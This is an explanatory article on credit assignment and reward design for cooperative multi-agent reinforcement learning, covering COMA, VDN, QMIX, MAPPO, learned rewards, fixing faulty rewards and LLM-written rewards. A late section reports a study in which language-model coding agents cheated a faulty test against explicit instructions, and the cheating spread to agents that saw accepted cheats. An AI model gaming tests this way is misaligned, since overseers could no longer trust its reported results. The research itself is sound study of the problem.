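COMA doesn't need the extra simulations or the default action that a difference reward requires. It also keeps the critic's output small. Five robots with six actions each have 7,776 joint actions, but the critic takes the other robots' actions as input and returns just six values, one for each action of the robot in question. Even so, Rashid and colleagues consider such a critic impractical to train for more than a handful of agents.

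### Building the team's value from individual values

Sunehag and colleagues' own method, value-decomposition networks (VDN), gives each robot a network that assigns a value to each of its actions, based on its own observations. The algorithm adds up the values of the chosen actions and trains the sum to predict the team's total reward:

Q_team = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n.

Suppose the team earns 5 points whenever robot 1 drops off an item, while robot 2 wanders elsewhere. Only robot 1's observations reliably predict the points, so the sum of the two networks' outputs fits the team reward best when robot 1's network accounts for most of the 5 points. After training, each robot takes its own highest-valued action, which also gives the highest sum.

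In one of Sunehag and colleagues' tests, two agents fetched items through a maze, and the team received 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. The learned values mostly separated the two agents' contributions. One agent's value rose as it approached the drop-off point while the other's did not, although both received the same reward. Across seven tasks, the versions with value decomposition clearly outperformed both independent learners and a single learner that controlled both agents. But in the hardest fetching task, which had one narrow corridor, an agent could still become lazy even with value decomposition, unless the two agents' networks shared their weights.

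A sum cannot represent every team task. To illustrate with payoffs from Rashid and colleagues, suppose action B means pulling a heavy load and action A means waiting. One robot can barely shift the load, but two can move it properly.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Team reward | Best fit by a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | −1.5 |
| A | B | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | A | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | B | 8 | 6.5 |

In a sum of per-robot values, robot 1's switch from waiting to pulling must add the same amount whatever robot 2 does. Here it adds 1 if robot 2 waits and 7 if robot 2 pulls. The best fit still ranks pulling together first, so the robots would choose correctly if this were their only decision. The error in the fitted values matters when they have to choose between this task and another one. Rashid and colleagues let agent 1 first decide whether the team would face this table or one that always paid 7. VDN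 estimated this table's best result at 6.51 instead of 8, so the team took the certain 7.

Their own method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a more flexible function, a mixing network that combines the individual values into a team value using weights that depend on the full state. The weights cannot be negative, so raising one robot's value never lowers the team's, and each robot can still pick its own highest-valued action without consulting the others. In the same test, QMIX learned the table correctly and earned 8.

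Because of the restriction on its weights, QMIX cannot represent a task in which a robot's best action depends on what its teammates are doing at that moment. In the crate example, a robot should go to the crate if the other one does and fetch a box otherwise. QMIX may still find the best behaviour. If the robots try all combinations equally often during training, the best fit the restriction allows gives 10 for moving the crate together and 1.33 for everything else, so both robots choose the crate. But if each robot goes to the crate less than about 2 percent of the time, the fit depends almost entirely on the other cases and ranks fetching boxes first. VDN is less flexible, and its fit ranks boxes first when each robot goes to the crate less than 10 percent of the time.

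### A shared critic, and the state of the comparison

The simplest of these methods hardly divides the credit at all. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tests two versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. In MAPPO, a critic with shared information predicts how much reward the team will get from the current state, and the robots learn from the difference between the prediction and the result. In IPPO, the critic uses only the robot's own observations.

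In the crate example with coin tosses, the critic predicts an average of 3.5. When one robot goes to the crate and the other fetches a box, the team scores 1, and MAPPO gives both robots −2.5, whereas COMA gave them −0.5 and −4.5. MAPPO needs many repetitions to learn which robot should have acted differently.

COMA did better than other methods with critics when it appeared in 2017. In 2020, Rashid and colleagues compared algorithms on 14 small battles in the video game StarCraft II. QMIX won the most overall, and VDN and even independent Q-learning significantly outperformed COMA. A year later, Yu and colleagues tuned PPO and QMIX equally thoroughly and found that PPO did as well or better in most tasks. In one battle with 27 units on the learners' side, MAPPO won 94 percent of the time, IPPO 70 percent and QMIX 39 percent. In six simulated soccer exercises, PPO succeeded in 66 to 95 percent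 of attempts, compared with 3 to 16 percent for QMIX. The soccer players could all see the whole field, which makes MAPPO and IPPO identical, so a shared critic cannot explain PPO's advantage there.

Recent comparisons mostly favour PPO too. Bahrpeyma, Heik and Reichelt (2026, *AssemblyGrid v1*) simulated a production floor of fixed robot arms, with up to 48 in the hardest scenarios. The arms pass parts to their neighbours and form temporary groups of two to four for some operations, and each acts on local information. The simulation leaves out grasping and detailed arm motion. MAPPO and IPPO learned to deliver products in all nine scenarios, but 84 of the 90 QMIX runs delivered nothing. QMIX's training diverged in the configuration the researchers used, so another configuration might do better.

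In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, MAPPO and IPPO did well in most scenarios, and IPPO was ahead in three. QMIX usually beat independent Q-learning. In the full eleven-a-side soccer simulation, both PPO methods lost heavily to the hand-coded team. MAPPO's average goal difference was no better than IPPO's, even though its critic received a 136-number description of the whole field. Qin and colleagues did not tune all their algorithms in the same systematic way, so small differences are hard to interpret.

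MAPPO and IPPO are reasonable methods to try first for a designer with a fast simulator. IPPO's results are surprising given how noisy a team reward is for each robot. One likely reason is that simulators supply millions of steps over which to average out the noise. Another is that the robots in many of these teams share a single network, so every robot's experience improves the same policy. None of these comparisons used physical robots, which would have much less data if they had to learn in an afternoon.

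### When a reward other than the goal works better

The team reward may be a poor guide even when the designer knows it exactly. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes using a reward to judge how well the team did from using it to guide each agent's choices. An agent that could plan perfectly would need only one reward for both, but an agent that can look just a few steps ahead may do better with a different reward guiding its choices.

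In their first task, two agents live in a small grid world with a shelter at the bottom. Food appears at the top of one of five corridors, six to eight moves from the shelter. The team earns 1 for each item of food and loses 1 for every step on which the shelter is broken. At each step, an intact shelter breaks with probability 0.3, and an agent has to be there to repair it. Before each move, an agent simulates possible futures between two and eight steps ahead. An agent at the shelter that simulates only three steps ahead finds no food, so the team reward gives it no reason to set out.

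Liu and colleagues let each agent learn its own reward:

R_i = team reward + θ_i × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the agent was last at its current location. With a positive θ_i, the agent is drawn to places it has not visited recently, which can bring it close enough to the food to plan the rest of the way. With a negative θ_i, it prefers to stay where it is. Both agents start with θ_i at 0, so at first they follow the plain team reward. An algorithm then adjusts each θ_i in the direction that seems to raise the team reward.

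Averaged over 100 runs, teams with learned rewards earned more of the original team reward at every computing budget tested, even though learning the rewards used some of that budget. Typically, one agent learned a slightly positive θ and gathered food, while the other learned a slightly negative θ and looked after the shelter. In an earlier conference paper, *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, Liu, Singh and colleagues report that runs without such a split earned less.

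The learned rewards also helped when the researchers gave the agents an extra action, staying put, which is useful at the shelter but not for finding food. At one planning setting, food gatherers guided by the team reward stayed put 1,113 times, compared with 185 times for those with learned rewards. At the greatest planning depth, agents with the plain team reward divided up the work as well as agents with learned rewards, or better. This supports the explanation that learned rewards make up for short planning.

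In the second task, two agents had to trap a moving prey in a corner, and neither needed a special role. Learned rewards again beat the team reward, but a single learned reward for both agents did better than two separate ones. Learned rewards helped here by encouraging exploration, and learning two only made the problem harder.

These experiments involved two agents that already had a perfect model of their surroundings. Liu and colleagues also chose the form of the bonus themselves, leaving one number per agent to learn. They compared learned rewards with planning directly on the team reward, so their results do not show whether learned rewards would beat COMA, QMIX or MAPPO. A later method, LIIR, combines the two approaches by learning an extra reward for each agent, aiming to raise the team reward. Rashid and colleagues say it needs much more computation than QMIX and has not been shown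 to work with large teams.

### Learning rewards without shared information

Akella (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*. Three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent had its own policy and a small network that learned an extra reward from local observations alone. Akella trained agents with this method, with MAPPO and with IPPO for 5,000 episodes each, using three random seeds.

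| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| Learned individual rewards | −24.20 | 0.89 |
| IPPO | −23.19 | 0.96 |

Akella concludes that agents need centralised training for tasks that require close coordination. But the point of the task was to cover landmarks, and MAPPO covered the fewest despite earning by far the highest reward. Akella interprets this as sophisticated positioning that reduces the total distance to the landmarks.

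The reward figures suggest another explanation. The task's own reward consists of negative distances and collision penalties, so it cannot be above zero. MAPPO's 1.92 must therefore include the bonuses that Akella added for approaching and covering landmarks. According to the text, all three methods received these bonuses, but the table of settings lists them only for MAPPO and IPPO. If the scores include different bonuses, they are not comparable. The text also gives one learning rate for all the methods, while the table gives MAPPO a higher one.

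The large gap between MAPPO and IPPO also conflicts with earlier evidence from Yu and colleagues, who tested both on the same kind of landmark task with ten seeds and found little difference. The finding that the learned rewards did no better than IPPO is more credible, although it comes from just one reward network and one task, as Akella acknowledges.

Akella also argues, in a proof sketch, that rewards that depend only on an agent's own state and action cannot capture how the agents' choices affect one another. The formal claim is that an equilibrium under such rewards is not necessarily the best outcome for the team. This is true, but it is equally true when every robot receives the team reward, as the crate example shows. The sketch also omits the task's own reward when comparing the individual and team objectives, although the agents receive that reward too and it depends on what all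 of them do.

Individual rewards based only on local information can still help a team coordinate. The plain bonus of 6 for reaching the crate depends only on the robot's own position, and it removes the team's bad equilibrium. Liu and colleagues' bonuses depended only on each agent's own movements, and they improved the division of labour. It is harder to tell whether robots can discover good rewards of this kind without shared information, and one weak result is not enough to decide.

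### The score is still the designer's job

With a shared team reward, the designer no longer has to split the score, choose a default action for each robot or predict how much one robot delays another. But the designer has to provide a training environment, usually one in which the algorithm can observe the whole team.

The team reward itself still has to be designed, partly because the true goal often gives too little feedback. The StarCraft comparisons measure how many battles each algorithm wins, but the standard training reward also gives points for damaging and killing enemy units. Qin and colleagues' soccer environment can add a shared bonus when the ball reaches a more valuable position than any earlier in the episode. They designed the bonus this way so that a team cannot collect it repeatedly by moving the ball back and forth.

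Better credit assignment cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. In the traffic simulation, a perfect critic would have given the most credit to the cars that blocked the on-ramps.

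## Finding and repairing a faulty reward

When a trained team doesn't do what its owner wanted, the fault may lie in the team score, the individual rewards or the learning. These faults can produce similar behaviour, but each needs a different repair. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the most dangerous failure is one where the algorithm does well on its logged training reward but fails at the real objective. It advises designers to identify the faulty part before they change the algorithm.

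### Telling the faults apart

A designer can start by comparing the rewards the robots received, the team score, and what the owner actually got.

| Robots' rewards | Team score | Result for the owner | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Poor | Individual rewards | Change one robot's action in recorded situations and see whether its reward and the team score move together |
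| High | High | Poor | Team score, or the simulator | Watch the robots and measure something the score leaves out |
| Low | Low | Poor | Learning | Work out what a known good behaviour would earn from the same rewards |

"High" and "low" mean little without something to compare them with. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives a small example with one agent on a 5 × 5 grid. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −0.1 for each other step and normally −10 for falling into a pit. When Jueng changed the pit's value to +5, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs. The grid is small enough to calculate the best policy exactly, and under the edited reward that policy still goes to the goal, which is worth 6.38 from the start, compared with about 4.0 for a pit. Jueng at first mistook the result for reward hacking, but the agent kept falling into a pit because one was four steps away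 and ended the episode, so the agent rarely got as far as the goal, which was eight steps away.

With the pit at +20, the agent behaved in the same way, but this time because the pit was worth 16.86 and going there was the best policy. Going to the pit is the best policy when the pit value is above 7.774, and the designer then needs a different reward. Below that value, the agent needs more exploration.

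Nobody can calculate the best policy for a realistic robot team, but the designer can compare the learners with a hand-written controller by running it and adding up the rewards it would have received. If the hand-written team does the job well but scores lower than the learners, the rewards favour the wrong behaviour. If it scores higher, the learners have failed to find a policy that is better under their own rewards. They may need more training, or they may be stuck in an equilibrium, like the two robots that fetch boxes instead of moving the crate. The designer can check by changing one robot's behaviour at a time. If no change raises that robot's own reward, longer training probably won't help.

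Robots can earn low individual rewards and a low team score even when learning has worked. The ten robots that crowd into the narrow passage do poorly on both, although each has learned exactly the behaviour its reward reinforced. The check on individual rewards reveals this, so it makes sense to run it before blaming the learning algorithm.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, turned some of these patterns into automatic warnings for single agents, mostly in small grid worlds. One warning appears when the average training reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in fewer than 20 percent of its attempts. This fits a case they found in which the agent received a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, walked in circles, and completed the task about 5 percent of the time.

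The warning could also do harm. In a small test with three runs per setting, switching it off raised success on one task from 71 to 100 percent, apparently because false alarms had led to unnecessary changes. The best thresholds differed between tasks. A warning is therefore a reason to check what the agent is doing before changing the reward.

### Two cooks and a counter

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) followed one fault from symptom to repair in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two agents make soup. In the layout they studied most closely, a counter separates the agents. One of them, the supplier, has to pass ingredients and dishes across it to the other, who can reach the pots.

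The team earns 20 for delivering a soup with three onions and nothing for any other soup. Each cook learns from half of that reward plus bonuses for its own actions. The simulator's built-in bonuses are 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when one is useful, and 5 for collecting a cooked soup.

The simulator also lets the cooks start cooking before the recipe is complete, and it gives the bonus of 5 for any cooked soup. In 150 test episodes after training, the cooks delivered 407 soups. All were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

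The shortcut gave the cook at the pot as much reward per onion as a valid soup. A one-onion soup earns the cook 3 + 5 = 8, while a valid three-onion soup earns 3 × 3 + 5 + 10 = 24, or 8 per onion. But the one-onion soup brings its reward sooner and needs less help from the supplier, who gets no bonus for passing onions. The cooks were therefore collecting plenty of reward while the team scored nothing, which suggests that the fault lay in the individual rewards.

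Urgun and Gungor located the fault by replaying recorded situations in the simulator. In each one, they compared what a cook would receive for acting with what it would receive for standing still, while the other cook stood still in both cases:

gap = reward for acting − reward for staying still.

The gap should be negative when the action is a mistake. The built-in bonuses gave a gap of +5 for collecting a worthless soup. The gap for starting to cook an incomplete recipe was 0, so nothing discouraged that mistake.

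A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then received these measurements and revised the reward, which was a short computer program. It could read the simulator's code, examine earlier training runs and try changes in brief tests. It produced two candidate rewards in each of two rounds, and the second round started from the better candidate of the first.

| Reward | Gap for starting an invalid soup | Gap for collecting an invalid soup | Team return | Invalid soups per episode |
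|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Penalise both mistakes | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Smaller penalties, shared credit for placing ingredients | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| The same, with the collecting gap made negative | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| The same, with credit to the supplier when the other cook collects a valid soup | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

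The return is the team's reward from deliveries in an episode, so 128.7 means between six and seven valid soups. Penalising the mistakes removed them, but the cooks then delivered nothing. They had lost an easy source of reward, and the supplier still got no reward for passing onions until a valid delivery happened, which was unlikely by chance.

The return rose once both cooks received credit for useful placements, but this version also added a small penalty for holding a dish too early. The gap for collecting invalid soups was still very slightly positive, yet the cooks made few of them. With the final version, the cooks made more invalid soups than with the previous two, but they also delivered more valid ones. Urgun and Gungor selected it on return alone.

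### Who receives the credit

Urgun and Gungor then isolated the effect of sharing the reward. For a useful placement, the selected reward gives 4.5 to the cook who makes it and 1.5 to the supplier. In a control version, the cook at the pot receives all 6. The other terms and the total given to the team stayed the same.

With the control version, the average return fell by 67.7, to 0.4, and useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The simulator's original bonuses gave almost the same result. The average return was 65.6 when the cooks split the bonuses equally, which Urgun and Gungor call the manual reward, and 0.4 when each bonus went only to the cook who acted.

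The supplier received a reward of 10 for each valid delivery in every version, so a pair that already delivered regularly would have had an incentive to continue. Shared credit probably matters most before deliveries become regular, when a supplier could pass onions for a long time without being rewarded.

This result depends on the learning algorithm. Urgun and Gungor used a variant of MAPPO that keeps each agent's reward separate. If the algorithm had trained both cooks on the sum of their rewards, as many cooperative methods do, training would have been the same under both versions. Designers who use such methods avoid this fault, though they still have to deal with the noise in a team reward.

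### Foraging, and how far the evidence goes

The same method revealed a different fault in a foraging task. Two agents on a 10 × 10 grid had 50 steps to collect three items of food, and both had to be beside an item to collect it. The hand-written reward gave each agent credit for getting closer to its own nearest food, which can draw the agents apart.

To measure this, Urgun and Gungor identified a common target, the food that both agents could reach soonest, and recorded the more distant agent's distance from it. The hand-written reward gave an agent 0.056 on average for approaching its own nearest food while increasing this distance. The revised reward penalised such moves by 0.010 and raised the reward for progress toward the common target from 0.031 to 0.086.

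| Reward | Share of food value collected | Episodes with all food collected |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.704 | 46.0% |
| Hand-written | 0.664 | 43.3% |
| Language model, one program per request | 0.742 | 60.0% |
| Language model with tools | 0.747 | 52.7% |
| Language model with tools and incentive measurements | 0.882 | 75.3% |

The hand-written reward used a potential that points each agent toward its own target. Potential-based rewards leave the best policies unchanged, and the agents learned faster with this one than with the task reward alone. Their final performance was slightly lower, although the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. A potential of this kind can therefore be of little use in practice.

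In the kitchen with the counter, new training runs reached a return of 87.2 with the reward that the language model revised using incentive measurements, and 37.3 with the reward it revised using the same tools but no measurements. In a second kitchen, where each cook could work alone, the returns were much closer, at 380.4 and 372.1, because the model found the problem with invalid soups even without the measurements.

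Training for twice as long narrowed the revised reward's lead over the other rewards in the first kitchen. It then reached 168.0, compared with 163.1 for the reward from a language model that wrote one program per request. The confidence intervals for its advantage over each alternative included zero. The evidence that the revised reward helped the cooks learn faster is stronger than the evidence that it improved their final performance.

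Urgun and Gungor ran each reward search only once and trained five teams with each result, so the methods might rank differently if the searches were repeated. They also designed separate measurements for each task, so the language model did not have to work out some things for itself, such as which soups are worthless. All their tasks involved two simulated agents. A larger team would have more possible conflicts of this kind, and nobody has shown that a designer could list them all in advance.

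### Rewards written by language models

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known early system that uses a language model, GPT-4, to write reward code for robots. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 reward programs. The system trains a simulated robot with each program that runs, and rates the results with a task score that people supply. It then prompts the model for 16 improved versions, giving it the best program and a summary of how each term of the reward changed during training. A full search has five rounds.

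Eureka's rewards did better than those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks for single robots and robot hands. On one group of tasks, average performance relative to the experts fell by 28.6 percent when the model saw only the task score, without the summary of separate terms. A score shows that a reward is failing but gives little indication of which term to change.

Eureka automates the design of a reward for a given score, but people still supply the score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this score may not match what people want. They showed 20 people videos of two simulated humanoid runners, one trained with Eureka's best reward and the other with a reward the model had revised after a person's written comments. A large majority preferred the second runner, which was slightly slower but steadier.

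*LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a robot team. The robots had to spread evenly inside a given shape, such as a letter, without colliding. A language model wrote two programs from a description of the task. One is a reward that gives a robot 1 if it is inside the shape, is clear of its neighbours and has finished exploring nearby empty space, and 0 otherwise. The other is a simple controller that pulls the robot toward the shape, pushes it away from neighbours and matches its speed to theirs. During training, the algorithm penalises a policy for departing from this controller.

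Zhu and colleagues measured the results by coverage and evenness rather than by the reward. With 30 simulated robots, the new method averaged 0.584 coverage over 26 letters, compared with 0.582 for a carefully hand-designed controller and 0.563 for robots trained with a hand-written reward. They also ran all the methods on eight physical robots, and with the new method the robots formed the shapes evenly and without collisions. The review *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) counts this among the few combinations of language models and multi-robot learning tested on hardware.

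The comparison does not show that the model wrote a better reward than a person, because the robots with the hand-written reward had no simple controller to imitate. When Zhu and colleagues removed the controller from their own method, training took nearly twice as long, and the robots still collided and spaced themselves badly when forming the letters L and T. The researchers concede that the reward was too simple for some shapes.

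People also put a lot of work into the model's instructions. With guiding questions and a set of ready-made functions, 68.5 percent of 200 attempts produced programs with the intended logic. The figure fell to 2.5 percent without the functions, and to 1 percent without the functions or the questions.

Other evidence is mixed. In *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2025) report that for coordinating platoons of vehicles, rewards from a language model performed 10 percent better on average than human-designed ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues tested a single agent on a task where it has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Rewards that a language model wrote in one attempt led to an average success rate of 58.3 percent, and the results varied enormously between attempts. With up to three revisions, the average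 was 97.6 percent, compared with 100 percent for a hand-written reward.

Much of that improvement came from telling the model which mistakes are common. With only the success rate and the average reward as feedback, revision led to 68.6 percent. In a stricter comparison, where the single attempt got the same advice as the revisions, none of the six differences across three models and two tasks was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

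### Does stating the goal in words end reward engineering?

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that designing rewards by hand for teams is becoming obsolete. They think people should state goals in ordinary language and let language models turn those goals into rewards and adjust the rewards as the agents learn. They argue that words preserve more of what people mean than a weighted sum does, and that an instruction such as "minimize collisions while maximizing throughput" applies to 2 robots or 20 without new weights.

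A warehouse owner can read and correct a sentence more easily than twenty lines of code, and a model can try many rewards in the time a person needs to write one. But a learning robot still receives a number, so someone or something has to decide how many deliveries are worth one collision. The sentence about collisions and throughput doesn't give that weight, so the model chooses it.

Su and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Most of their evidence comes from single agents, and they describe direct multi-agent demonstrations as limited, typically involving 2 to 10 agents. A model may write a reward that looks sensible but is unsafe. An instruction to "cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of the way or actively helping. They expect people to refine model-written rewards for now. They also propose five experiments to test the claim, including one with teams of 2 to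 50 agents, but do not report running them.

The results with the two cooks are mixed. A language model wrote the repaired reward and found the combination of changes without a person's help. But without measurements of who was rewarded for what, the same model with the same tools produced a reward that did worse than the hand-written one with equal sharing, which scored 65.6. The model had also started its search from the faulty built-in bonuses. These results suggest that people are moving from writing reward terms to deciding what to measure and which outcomes count as mistakes.

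Practice also falls short of the claim. *LERO* (2025), which uses language models to design rewards for teams, identifies credit assignment as a significant gap in such research. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) still set its swarm's reward weights by trial and error during a pilot phase.

### When one agent's exploit reaches the others

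A fault in a score does more damage if the agent that finds an exploit spreads it to others. Vaid (2026) studied this spread in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with language-model agents that write software. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the problem.

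In the main experiments, agents could see code that teammates had submitted, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone, but 94 percent cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. Among agents that saw only honest work, 4 percent cheated. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

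Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30 percent of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents said nothing, compared with 12 percent in networks where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

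The habit did not always last. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a similar episode at Google DeepMind, where an exploit found by one of 100 research agents spread through a shared library without anyone planting it.

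These results do not carry over directly to robot teams. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, and the first cheat was usually planted. The agents copied from text they had read, and their underlying models did not change. A robot that learns by trial and error has no record of accepted work to read.

Exploits could still spread among robots by other routes. If all the robots share one network, what one robot learns changes how all of them behave. Evolutionary methods copy high-scoring programs into the next generation, even if their scores come from an exploit. The findings apply more directly to groups of language-model agents that write rewards for robots and can see which of the other agents' rewards passed a test. Vaid suggests that a system should mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before then.

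### Checks before deployment

Before loading a trained policy onto a fleet, a designer can check it with a measure that training never used. For the cooks this was the number of invalid soups, and for the shape-forming robots it was coverage. The measure also has to stay out of the design process, because if the designer keeps adjusting the reward until the number of invalid soups falls, that number becomes part of the objective and is no longer an independent check. For this reason, Urgun and Gungor set aside 33 recorded situations and did not use them to revise the reward.

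Some checks need no training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes eight simple tests for reward functions and applies them to 19 publications on self-driving cars, revealing several common flaws. A designer of a robot team can also list things the robots should never do and calculate the reward for each. For example, a single replay of a cook collecting a worthless soup would have shown that this action received a bonus of 5.

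The designer should also repeat the training from new random starting points. The cooks' final reward produced a return of 128.7 in the run used to select it, but an average of 87.2 over five new runs. Some drop is normal, because the candidate that scores best of several in a single run usually owes part of its score to luck.

Tests with larger teams can reveal conflicts that a small trial misses. In the passage example, suppose the designer tests the reward for short trips with five robots. All five learn to use the passage, and their total of 25 minutes is the best possible, so the reward passes the test. With ten robots, the same reward leads too many of them to use the passage. The designer therefore needs to test at the size of the planned fleet, and preferably above it in case the owner buys more robots.

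Physical trials come last because they are slow and a failure can break something. They are the only way to test for errors in the simulator, such as the one that let hide-and-seek agents ride on boxes. It is sensible to begin with a few slow robots and someone ready to stop them, and to record the result the owner wants as well as the score.

A few successful runs are weak evidence that accidents are rare. After 30 independent runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be almost 10 percent per run, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To rule out a rate of 5 percent, the team would need 59 runs without a collision, and they would have to restart the count after any change to the reward that alters the robots' behaviour.
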